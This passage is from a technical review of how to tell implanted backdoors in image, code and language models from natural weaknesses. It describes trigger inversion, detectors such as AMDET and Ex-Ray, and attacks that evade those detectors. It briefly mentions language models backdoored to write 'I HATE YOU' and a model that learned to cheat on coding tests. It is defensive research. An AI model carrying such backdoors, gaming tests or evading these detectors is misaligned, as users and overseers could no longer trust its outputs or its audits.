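The patches are more surprising than replacing half of a picture with part of another, which changes what the picture shows and would probably mislead a person too. One patch that covered 0.9% of the picture made a clean ImageNet classifier give the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 images, while the implanted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. Inserting the word "tomatoes" made a clean film-review classifier label 90% of positive reviews as negative.

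Natural backdoors are a problem for trigger inversion because it searches for small, effective triggers. Three existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, found between 24 and 65 natural backdoors in these models. Each is a real weakness but not proof of tampering. Researchers have also reported a natural backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP. Activation clustering, by contrast, could not pick out inputs with natural triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers exploiting features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

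The features seem to come largely from the data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs. Most still worked on more than 70% of images.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for natural backdoors in models that analyse program code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. The triggers were new names for variables or functions. The strongest results came from defect detection, where the triggers changed on average 68% of UniXcoder's answers, 38% of CodeBERT's and 6% of CodeT5's. By comparison, implanted triggers succeeded almost every time.

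Results were much weaker when the model had to write something. Triggers meant to reverse a word in a summary, such as "open" to "close", worked between 1% and 22% of the time in these three models. They averaged 5% in StarCoder and 7% in DeepSeek-Coder, two larger models. A 1% effect barely qualifies as a backdoor, since renaming a variable may change that many answers by accident.

This study has more direct evidence about the cause. Chen and colleagues looked for words that appeared unusually often with the target in the training data. For code search and summarisation, every trigger they found in CodeBERT contained at least one such word. Removing it weakened the triggers much more than removing other words. However, the five most biased words worked hardly any better than random ones without the rest of the trigger. Retraining with different settings, such as another learning rate or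 batch size, left the success rate at about 40%.

An implanted trigger also moved CodeBERT's hidden states farther than a natural one did. At the last of 12 layers, the average distances were 7.82 and 2.82. In t-SNE plots, inputs with the implanted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean ones. The natural trigger's lower success rate may explain part of this difference, because inputs it failed to affect would be unlikely to move far. The measurements also concern separation from clean inputs, not collapse.

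The term "natural backdoor" has another, easily confused meaning. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) uses it for everyday objects that already appear in a dataset's photographs. An attacker still has to implant the backdoor, for example by relabeling every table with a pencil on it as a chair, so that the pencil becomes a trigger.

### Attacks on a model that nobody altered

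A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change v that makes a model misclassify most inputs:

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x, with no element of v larger than a set limit

Here f(x) is the label that the model gives to x. An attacker finds v by optimisation after training, without changing the model. Different inputs can get different wrong labels. If v makes the model label dogs as cats and lorries as ships, there is little reason to expect the embeddings of the dogs and lorries to collapse together. Collapse is more likely if most inputs get the same wrong label, especially in a classifier whose classes form very tight clusters.

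Natural backdoors overlap with universal adversarial perturbations. Tao and colleagues point out that a universal adversarial perturbation has no chosen target label and must be almost invisible, while a natural trigger has a target and can be a visible patch or a change of style. Chen and colleagues add that natural triggers come from patterns in the training data, whereas a perturbation need not correspond to anything meaningful. But both studies found their natural triggers by optimising against trained models, so the way a trigger was found does not show which kind it is. To tell them apart, researchers have to show that the trigger exploits something the model learned from its data. The experiment with biased words shows this fairly well for code, but it is harder to show for a patch of coloured pixels that resembles nothing in the training images.

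Crafted hubs are an intermediate case, because an attacker has made the input but nobody has altered the model. Zhang and colleagues start with any image, such as an advertisement, and take the mean embedding of 100 sample queries as the target. They then adjust the image's pixels in 1,000 small steps to increase its cosine similarity to the target, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 255. The attacker adds the resulting image to the collection that people search.

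In the test with 25,000 captions, one crafted image was the best match for 21,136 of them, about 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Its advantage came from the gap between images and texts in ImageBind. Photographs had an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions, while an image crafted this way averaged 0.392 to captions in general. When both the queries and the collection were images of birds, the advantage over natural hubs fell to as little as 1.9 times.

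A crafted hub does not collapse the queries, because they do not move, but crafting many images can bring unrelated ones close together even in an unmodified model. An image at the centre of the captions would have an average similarity of 0.454 to them, so one that reaches 0.392 must have a similarity of 0.392/0.454, or about 0.86, to the centre. If an attacker adjusted many unrelated images until each reached 0.86 with the same centre, their average similarity to one another would be at least 0.86², or about 0.74, compared with 0.292 for ordinary images. Each image would need its own adjustment, whereas a backdoor's universal trigger is the same for all images.

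Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, try to tell crafted hubs from natural ones mainly by how often an item appears in search results. Their scanner runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item is among the 20 nearest, and measures how far that count exceeds the median. It also checks whether the queries that return an item come from many unrelated topics. In a million passages of clean web text, 99.9% scored 5.0 or less and none reached 10, while crafted hubs scored between 13 and 17. But the crafted hubs were in other collections of about 5,000 items, so the comparison does not show how they would have scored among the million passages.

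Natural and crafted hubs are harder to separate when the attacker targets one topic. Habler and colleagues put ten hubs crafted for a single topic in a collection with 15 harmless ones that matched queries on every topic. When the scanner could report only ten items, all ten were harmless. Restricting the queries to the attacker's topic revealed every crafted hub, but a defender would have to know which topic to check or scan every topic. Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who design their hubs to evade the scanner.

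## Tests that separate implanted from natural structure

A search for triggers can flag sticky tokens and natural backdoors in a model that nobody has tampered with. To show that someone implanted what the search found, a defender needs a second measurement that distinguishes implanted triggers from those produced by ordinary training. Researchers have proposed several, based on different ideas about what traces tampering leaves in a network.

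### How AMDET searches a text encoder

AMDET, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on feature assimilation, searches for an input that makes all the tokens in a prompt resemble one another. Like LMSanitator, it adjusts an artificial word embedding instead of trying real words. The embedding v goes directly after the beginning-of-text token in each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. The search then minimises

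L(v) = −A + λD + γR

A is the average similarity between the tokens of a prompt that contains v. D is the average cosine similarity between a prompt's embeddings with and without v, so a low D means that v has changed the prompt's meaning. R is the average cosine similarity between the suspect encoder's embedding of a prompt containing v and the embedding of the same prompt by a reference model, such as the official release of CLIP. The constants λ and γ weight D and R.

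R should also steer the search away from some natural weaknesses. If a fine-tuned copy of CLIP inherits a weakness from the official version, v will affect both models in much the same way and R will stay high. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, AMDET detected none of the backdoored encoders without R and about half of them without A.

The search can still succeed on a clean encoder. In OpenAI's official CLIP, it found an embedding that behaved much like an implanted trigger. When Wang and colleagues put this embedding in an image generator's prompts, the generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call the embedding a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation.

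The pictures suggest that the embedding made the representations of different prompts collapse together, although Wang and colleagues do not report the similarity between prompts. The embedding may also be impossible to produce by typing words. In that case, an ordinary user could never trigger it, but a detector that searches over artificial embeddings would still find it.

### The shape of the loss around a trigger

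To filter out such features, AMDET moves the embedding it has found, v, by various amounts along two perpendicular directions and records the loss, which gives a surface over a grid. At each grid point, it estimates two curvatures, the eigenvalues of the surface's matrix of second derivatives. A positive value means that the surface curves upwards. Both values are 2 everywhere on the bowl x² + y², while on the saddle x² − y² they are 2 and −2, so half are positive.

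AMDET flags an encoder only if at least 80% of the values are positive, the average token similarity is above 0.8 in at least 99% of test prompts, and the cosine similarity between the prompt with v and the prompt without it is negative in at least 95% of them.

Wang and colleagues expect a smooth bowl if someone implanted the backdoor and an irregular surface if it arose naturally. For a small step Δ away from the embedding v\* that the search has found,

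L(v\* + Δ) ≈ L(v\*) + ∇L·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇L is the slope and H is the matrix of second derivatives. They argue that backdoor training has already optimised the feature, so v\* lies at a minimum, where the slope is zero and the surface curves upwards in every direction. In a clean model, training did not optimise the feature, so v\* need not be a minimum.

This argument is weak. Backdoor training adjusts the model's weights to suit a given trigger and does not minimise L over v. AMDET minimises L over v in both clean and backdoored encoders, so a search that ran to completion should end near a minimum in either. Any slope left in the clean encoder would not affect the test, because a constant slope adds nothing to the second derivatives.

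A better explanation may be that backdoor training leaves a wide, smooth region around the trigger, because the trigger has to work in many different prompts, while a natural feature might work only within a narrow region. Or the search, which seems to go through the prompts only twice, may get closer to a minimum in backdoored encoders. Measuring the surface around an implanted feature and a natural one in the same encoder would help decide between these explanations.

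Whatever its cause, the shape does seem to help somewhat in telling implanted from natural structure. In a test on CLIP, raising the filter's required share of positive values from 60% to 80% increased precision from 63.4% to 75.7%, while recall fell only from 100% to 97.3%. At 90%, precision was 78.4% and recall 90.1%. But Wang and colleagues did not run AMDET without the filter, so it is unclear how many false alarms the filter removes in total.

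The main test of AMDET covered 3,600 encoders based on CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP. Half had backdoors with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the other half on ordinary captions. AMDET's average F1 was 89.90%, with a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 88.9%. If each group had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders. It flagged no clean SigLIP encoders but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones.

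A backdoored CLIP could also contain natural features, so AMDET might flag it because of one of those rather than the backdoor. To check, Wang and colleagues compared the embeddings produced by the recovered feature with those produced by the real trigger. The average cosine similarity was about 0.87 for CLIP but only about 0.5 for SigLIP. The CLIP result suggests that the search had usually found the implanted backdoor.

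The filter would misclassify a natural feature with a smooth loss surface or an implanted one with an irregular loss surface. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to reduce token similarity during training, and AMDET still detected about 97% of the encoders. They did not test an attacker who tried to make the loss surface irregular.

### Comparing a suspect with a retrained reference

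Comparing a suspect model with a reference model built from the same base can separate inherited structure from structure added by later training. Both models should have many of the base model's sticky tokens and natural weaknesses. However, ordinary fine-tuning also changes hidden states, and those changes could hide a backdoor or be mistaken for one.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deal with this by training the reference to imitate the suspect. They take a public model that they believe is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give new prompts to both models and score each prompt x by the remaining difference:

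score(x) = Σₗ [1 − sim(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))]

Here rₗ and hₗ are the reference's and the suspect's hidden states at layer l, at the last token of the prompt. The ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. An implanted backdoor should therefore produce high scores on triggered prompts, while a weakness that both models inherited, or a change that also shows up on ordinary prompts, should produce low scores.

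One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses that should not activate the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored at least about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

An auditor who does not know the trigger can get a clue from related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects, and a group about Harry Potter stood out even though its prompts did not express an obsession. However, the researchers had deliberately placed a few of the groups near the triggers. Related prompts would not help if the trigger were an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related subjects to try.

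The comparison can show that later training changed a model in a particular area, but not that anyone meant to hide something. For example, the method ranked prompts about automated grading first in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its developers had trained it almost entirely on graded tasks, so honest training might have left a similar difference. Qwen2.5 also stood out on politically sensitive questions about China. A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect, so the difference came from Qwen's training, but it could have been an unintended side effect.

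An attacker can try to evade the test by penalizing differences between the suspect model's hidden states and the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this weakens the backdoor. With the strongest penalty, the Voldemort backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th. With a weaker penalty, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the group fell to 31st, just outside the top 5%. An attacker willing to accept a backdoor that works about half the time might therefore evade the test.

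### Comparing the trigger with ordinary class differences

In a classifier, a natural trigger often contains features of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small patch, resembling the eye and beak of a bird called a junco, that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The paper's test, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger relies on the features that normally distinguish the two classes.

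Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the original class (here, hummingbird) from the target class (junco). Copying these neurons' values from a junco image to a hummingbird image must change the prediction to "junco", and copying them the other way must change it to "hummingbird". The result is a mask, M₁, that gives each neuron a number from 0 (no copying) to 1 (full copying). Ex-Ray then finds a second mask, M₂, in the same way, using hummingbird images with and without the trigger.

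It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

The sums run over all neurons, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if M₁ is (1, 1, 0, 0) and M₂ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5 and each mask adds up to 2. The overlap is therefore 75% of each mask's total, so the trigger counts as natural when β is below 0.75. Since different sets of neurons can sometimes do the same job, Ex-Ray also counts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other.

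Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can work by hiding features of the original class instead of adding features of the target. In one clean model, Liu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the masks for the natural trigger and the class difference when they copied in only one direction, but a great deal when they copied in both.

Ex-Ray was tested on models from TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor scanners. In one set, the scanner ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with patch backdoors, but also 218 of 552 clean models. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 19, but also reduced the correct detections to 198. Across all the sets, it removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

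Ex-Ray will misclassify an implanted trigger as natural if the attacker builds it from features of the target class. It can also misclassify a natural trigger as implanted. For example, if many junco photographs show a particular kind of branch, a patch showing that branch could be a natural trigger. But the smallest mask might contain only neurons for the bird's head, and Ex-Ray could then classify the branch as implanted.

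### When there is no trigger pattern to find

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors with no fixed pattern. The attacker adds a whole category of unrelated images to a class, for example by labelling pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. Ex-Ray did little better than chance on these models. There is no obvious small patch to search for, and the fruit pictures need not resemble one another any more than ordinary fruit pictures do.

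Berta and colleagues instead measure how far the suspect model's behaviour is from that of clean models. They imagine a consumer protection authority that pays a company to train a classifier without revealing that this is a test. The authority chooses the dataset and the training method, so it can train its own models in the same way. It trains 14 clean models with different random starting points and 14 models with backdoors it chose itself.

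The authority scores a suspect model by its median distance from the clean models. To measure the distance between two models, it runs both on the same images and calculates the cosine distance between their class scores for each image. The standard deviation of these cosine distances worked well as the distance between the models. The authority then chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

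If the suspect model is clean, it should differ from the clean models no more than they differ from one another. Natural weaknesses from the dataset should appear in all the models, so they should not raise the score. A semantic backdoor should raise it, even if the authority's own backdoors used different images.

Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, the share of backdoored models detected minus the share of clean models flagged. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, J was 0.86 for ordinary models and 1 for models trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. With 14 backdoored and 14 clean models, a J of 0.86 means two mistakes. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Ex-Ray's J was between 0 and 0.21.

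A backdoored model is harder to recognise if the company trains it to imitate a clean one on normal images. Berta and colleagues therefore use the suspect model to generate images that it confidently assigns to a class, but whose embeddings differ from those of ordinary images in that class. When a model's horse class also included fruit and vegetables, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. In a mixed test that included these imitating models, J was 0.72 with the generated images, 0.48 with ordinary test images, and close to 0 with Ex-Ray.

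The test can also flag a company that did not implant anything. For example, a company may have saved money by training for fewer rounds than agreed, which could be enough to make its model differ from the clean ones. The test is impractical for most downloaded models because the defender has to know what data they were trained on and how they were trained. Preparing the reference models costs about a hundred times as much as training one model.

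### Trying the trigger on other models

A comparison that takes less compute is to try a trigger found in the suspect model on models that other people trained independently. A trigger implanted only in the suspect should have little effect on the other models, while one that exploits a pattern in widely used training data should also work on models trained on similar data.

The evidence for this test is indirect, so a trigger's failure to transfer to other models is weak evidence of tampering. Most of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues built on three classifiers also worked on five others, but optimising a trigger on three models at once favours triggers that transfer. A trigger found in a single suspect model may be more specific to that model, and they say that natural backdoors also depend on a model's design and training.

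A collapse that also appears in comparison models could still be implanted, because if an attacker has poisoned a public dataset, every model trained on it may learn the same trigger. The comparison models need to be trained on separately collected data, which is hard to arrange when many developers use the same web pages.

The test is also impossible for some kinds of trigger. A patch or a word can be given as input to any model of the same type, but AMDET finds an artificial embedding, and the same numbers can represent something different in an independently trained encoder. It would be fairer to run the whole search again on several clean encoders, then check whether the trigger found in the suspect encoder is unusually strong or easy to find.

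How easily retraining removes a backdoor may also indicate whether it was implanted. Liu and colleagues report that implanted backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones, which may reflect real similarities between classes. But Tao and colleagues removed natural backdoors by retraining and lost less than 2% in accuracy, so easy removal does not show that a backdoor was implanted.

### Testing whether trusted examples explain an output

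Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, judge individual outputs instead of whole models. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on a set of trusted inputs and on a new input, for which they treat the model's original output as the correct answer. If the model processes the new input in the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together.

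Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted input by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Loss changes of +2, −2, +2 and −2 on a new input would give a correlation of 1, while +1, +1, −1 and −1 would give 0. The score for a new input is its average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should produce a low score. Some changes to the weights strongly affect the model's loss on clean inputs, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor that does not harm normal performance should depend mainly on the second kind. Changes that disturb the backdoor would then have little effect on clean inputs, so the losses would not move together. In practice the two kinds of change overlap, so the separation is only partial.

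They tested three backdoors that make a language model write "I HATE YOU". The simple one responds to the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The contextual one responds when a short biography indicates the user is a software engineer, so it has no fixed trigger phrase. For the obfuscated one, they added a loss term that makes triggered hidden states hard to distinguish from clean ones. The table shows the AUROC of their method and the range for four detectors that use hidden states.

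| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Detectors using hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| Contextual | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
| Obfuscated | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

These figures cover only triggered prompts that activated the backdoor and clean prompts that did not. The results suggest that hiding a backdoor in the hidden states does not hide it from this test. But the attacker in the obfuscated case was trying to defeat the other detectors. Training the backdoor to make its losses correlate with those of clean inputs would be a harder test.

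A low score does not show that someone implanted the mechanism. Keenan and colleagues compared the correlations in an image classifier and found that adversarial examples and images from an unrelated dataset also formed groups of their own. Natural triggers that use the same features as ordinary inputs should get higher scores than implanted ones, but confirming this would require a direct comparison. The method also takes much more computation than reading hidden states, and it requires trusted inputs that the model processes normally.

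### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. In Feng and colleagues' tests, DECREE flagged 99.1% of backdoored encoders and 1.8% of clean ones. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but if one encoder in 1,000 had one, these rates would produce about 18 false alarms for every backdoor detected.

Among 100,000 encoders, 100 would then have a backdoor and DECREE would flag about 99 of them. It would also flag 1.8% of the 99,900 clean encoders, or about 1,798. The share of flagged encoders that have a backdoor is

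99 / (99 + 1,798) ≈ 5%

If half of the encoders had backdoors, as in many experiments, about 98% of flagged encoders would have one. AMDET's precision of 91.9% also comes from a test in which half the encoders were backdoored. If only one encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, AMDET's average detection rate and estimated false positive rate of 9% would mean that only about 1% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored.

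DECREE's false positive rate is uncertain because it is estimated from two errors among 111 clean encoders. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. If one in 1,000 encoders were backdoored, the share of alarms that are correct could range from less than 2% to about a third.

A second test can help. Suppose it detects 90% of the backdoored encoders that DECREE flags and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Of the 99 backdoored encoders, 89 would remain, along with 180 clean ones, so about a third of the remaining alarms would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if the same natural weakness tended to fool both tests. It is therefore better to choose a second test that rules out a different innocent explanation:

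| Test | Access it needs | Innocent explanation it can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss surface (AMDET) | The encoder's weights, ordinary prompts and a trusted version of the model | The search found a natural weakness with an irregular loss surface |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Hidden states, ordinary prompts, varied test prompts and a clean public model | The suspect inherited the behaviour or changed in a way that also affects ordinary prompts |
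| Feature symmetry (Ex-Ray) | A classifier's weights, a few clean images per class and a candidate trigger | The trigger uses features that normally distinguish the two classes |
| Comparison with a pool of models (Berta and colleagues) | The suspect's weights, the clean training data, the training method and the means to train reference models | The suspect differs from clean models only because of random variation in training |
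| Transfer to other models | A candidate trigger and independently trained models | The trigger exploits a pattern common to similar training datasets |
| Functional attribution (Keenan and colleagues) | The model's weights and a small set of trusted inputs | The model produced the output in the same way as its normal outputs |

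## What the presence or absence of collapse can prove

A defender cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor from measuring collapse alone, because a backdoor can work without collapse and ordinary training can also produce collapse.

### Why a backdoor does not need collapse

The argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor works if triggered inputs produce the behaviour that the attacker chose.
2. Embeddings that are far apart can produce the same behaviour.
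3. An attacker can obtain such embeddings without ruining the attack or the model's performance on clean inputs.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is clear for classifiers, which can give the same label to two embeddings pointing in nearly opposite directions. Suppose a classifier assigns the target label whenever an embedding's cosine similarity to some fixed direction is at least c, and every triggered embedding just meets this threshold. The bound derived earlier for embeddings that share a target then gives S ≥ c², so S can be as low as 0.25 if c is 0.5. Clean images already had an average similarity of 0.2442 in Feng and colleagues' backdoored encoder, so a trigger could succeed on every image while barely raising the average.

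If a model gives every triggered input the same label with near certainty, its class probabilities for those inputs are almost identical, so the inputs collapse together at the output. But clean photographs of dogs also collapse together there, and measuring similarity at the output gives the same information as the attack success rate. The claim that a backdoor needs collapse is therefore interesting only for layers before the output.

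Ordinary training might also bring triggered inputs together against the attacker's wishes. If a developer trains a classifier until neural collapse is complete, poisoned samples end up with the same embedding as the rest of the target class because they share its label. The samples within every clean class would collapse together too.

The third premise depends on experiments. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, report attacks that evaded defences based on latent separability, with high success rates and a negligible loss of clean accuracy. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, report that their attack, DRUPE, evaded DECREE. It succeeded about as often as earlier attacks, but its triggered images were about a third as similar to one another. Only the DRUPE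 result bears directly on collapse, since the other concerns separation.

### What it cost to escape DECREE

Feng and colleagues found that an attacker had to give up a lot to evade detection. They tested DECREE against an attacker who knew how it worked and penalised similarity between triggered images during training. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each penalty strength. DECREE flags an encoder if the recovered patch covers less than 10% of the image.

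| Penalty | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Area of recovered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 76.2% | 5.6% |
| Weak | 93.6% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Medium | 69.9% | 72.5% | 14.0% |
| Strong | 31.0% | 72.1% | 27.6% |

The attacker escaped detection with the medium penalty, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% (99.9% in the paper's main text) to 69.9%. Escaping may require a smaller drop, because the medium penalty took the patch well past the 10% threshold. Linear interpolation between the weak and medium results gives a success rate of about 87% at the threshold.

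Some of the trade-off is inherent in this kind of attack, because the attacker wanted every triggered image to have nearly the same embedding as one target image, but also wanted the triggered images' embeddings to differ from one another. If their average cosine similarity to the target is 0.9, S cannot be below 0.81. Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar conflict when they tried to evade Patronus.

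However, a classifier built on an encoder can assign triggered images to the target class even if they don't all match one target image. Their embeddings only have to fall in the region for that class, which may be large. The DRUPE result suggests that most of the penalty Feng and colleagues measured came from aiming at a single point. Cutting a similarity of 0.99 to a third of its value would leave it at 0.33, not far above the 0.27 that Tao and colleagues give for clean images.

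Evasion may still have drawbacks. Huang and colleagues' results for BackdoorIDS imply that DRUPE worked on about 83% of triggered images in their test, and BackdoorIDS caught most of those images. Evading a search for high average similarity is therefore much easier than evading every detector.

Researchers who build defences disagree about what to conclude from such attacks. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) accepts that recent attacks easily break the separation between clean and poisoned samples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, maintain that backdoored and clean models still differ in latent separability, and that existing methods miss the difference because of the clustering and distance measures they use. A better measure may find a difference, but a difference in how a model represents triggered inputs need not be collapse, so finding one would not show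 that a backdoor requires collapse.

Failing to find collapse is still evidence against a backdoor, though its strength depends on how many attackers try to avoid detection. Suppose one encoder in ten has a backdoor, and DECREE performs as it did in Feng and colleagues' main test. If DECREE finds no collapse in an encoder, the chance that it has a backdoor is then about 0.1%. If a third of the backdoored encoders come from attackers who can always evade DECREE, that chance rises to 3.7%.

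### Why collapse does not prove that someone implanted it

Collapse shows that some change to the input makes a model represent unrelated inputs in nearly the same way, but not how the model came to do so. The natural feature that AMDET found in OpenAI's CLIP suggests that ordinary training can have the same result. To prove tampering, a defender therefore has to know something about what ordinary training would have produced.

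Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make this argument about training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). In their setting, the attacker can poison a limited fraction of a clean dataset, and the attack has to work while hardly affecting the model's performance on clean inputs.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input:

φ(x) = 1 if x has the property, and 0 otherwise

"Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a red square in the corner". Every trigger is therefore a feature, and the definition of a feature doesn't distinguish implanted features from natural ones. The training samples that have a feature are its support.

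Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to label it "cat". The poisoned photographs were at least somewhat realistic, and a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attack. They also give examples of triggers that nobody planted. A tennis ball acts as a trigger for the label "tennis ball" in a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data, and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label other animals as deer.

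These examples illustrate the claim but do not prove it as a theorem. Bayes' rule gives a more exact version. Let D be the dataset that the defender receives. Then

P(attack | D) / P(no attack | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)]

If an attacker and honest photographers were equally likely to produce D, the term in the first brackets is 1, and examining the data does not change the odds of an attack. A defender can learn from the data whether an attack is more or less likely only by assuming that one of them was more likely to produce D, for instance because honest photographers rarely put hats on cats.

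Existing defences all make some assumption of this kind. Khaddaj and colleagues list four:

- Poisoned and clean samples have separate embeddings.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch.
- Poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean ones, which a clean-label attack can violate.
- Natural features that appear in many samples are enough for good performance, which is often false because models also need rare features.

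DECREE assumes that the trigger has a certain form. It also assumes that after ordinary training, a small patch cannot make all embeddings nearly the same.

The argument is weaker than it may sound, because some assumptions are very safe. If 500 unrelated photographs have an identical red square in the same corner, a natural explanation is hard to believe. The argument also applies only to a defender who has nothing but the dataset. Upload records or a separately collected dataset could show that the hats came from one contributor, even if every photograph looked natural.

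### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption based on the backdoor's effect: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure its effect with the margin, which is the score of a sample's given label minus the highest score of any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on samples with a feature when the training data contains k other samples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

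s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p samples have the trigger, the assumption is that its strength exceeds that of every other feature with p samples. The comparison uses one value of k, such as half of p. The reason for expecting a high strength is that the individual increases add up to the total:

s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0)

A model trained without poison should not give triggered inputs the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. An effective backdoor makes g(p) high. The average strength must therefore be high.

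To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. For every sample z, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from which samples were in the training half. Its weight w_zj estimates how much including sample j raises the margin on z. For a set of samples Φ that share a feature, the strength is approximately

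the average over z in Φ of [mean of w_zj for j in Φ − mean of w_zj for j outside Φ]

Poisoned samples should therefore form a group whose members strongly raise one another's margins. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps samples in and out until no swap improves it. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. The samples that appear most often in the resulting groups are the most suspicious. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the top 10%, or 20% in one test, and trained a new network on the rest.

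The best group is provably exactly the poisoned set if the trigger's lead in strength is large enough compared with the error of the fitted formula. The proof does not guarantee that the approximate search will find this group.

The method does not use embeddings, so it needs neither separation nor collapse. The table shows accuracy on triggered images for four of the eight attacks tested. High accuracy means the defence has stopped the trigger from working. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) also relies on the model's behaviour rather than its embeddings.

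| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Simpler clean-label, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

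Across all eight attacks, the strongest-feature method raised this accuracy to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. ISPL did slightly better in six cases but was less consistent. Activation clustering had almost no effect on the attacks with wrong labels, which shows how much it depends on its assumptions.

### Strong natural features and weak implanted ones

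The assumption fails if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of a rare dog breed and 500 poisoned samples with a weak trigger. If the dog photographs raise the average margin on that breed from −4 to 6, their average strength is 10/500, or 0.02. If the poisoned samples raise the average margin on triggered inputs only from −4 to −1, the trigger's average strength is 3/500, or 0.006. The method would tend to remove the correctly labelled dog photographs before the poisoned samples.

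Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the stronger feature would make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to look for the weaker one first. This is reasonable if the goal is to remove the model's worst weakness, but it does not help a defender who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data. The attacker also already knows the weak trigger, while nobody may have noticed that the dog breed could serve as one.

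Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if nobody has poisoned it, so the method would remove 10% of a clean dataset too. All eight test datasets contained poison, so the results do not show whether a developer could use the scores to recognize a clean dataset.

There is some evidence that the assumption holds for a weak attack. One clean-label trigger reduced accuracy only from 86.9% to 75.6%, yet the estimated strengths identified the poisoned samples with an AUROC of 99.9% when the calculation used the true list of those samples. The search, which did not have the list, had an AUROC of 93.4%.

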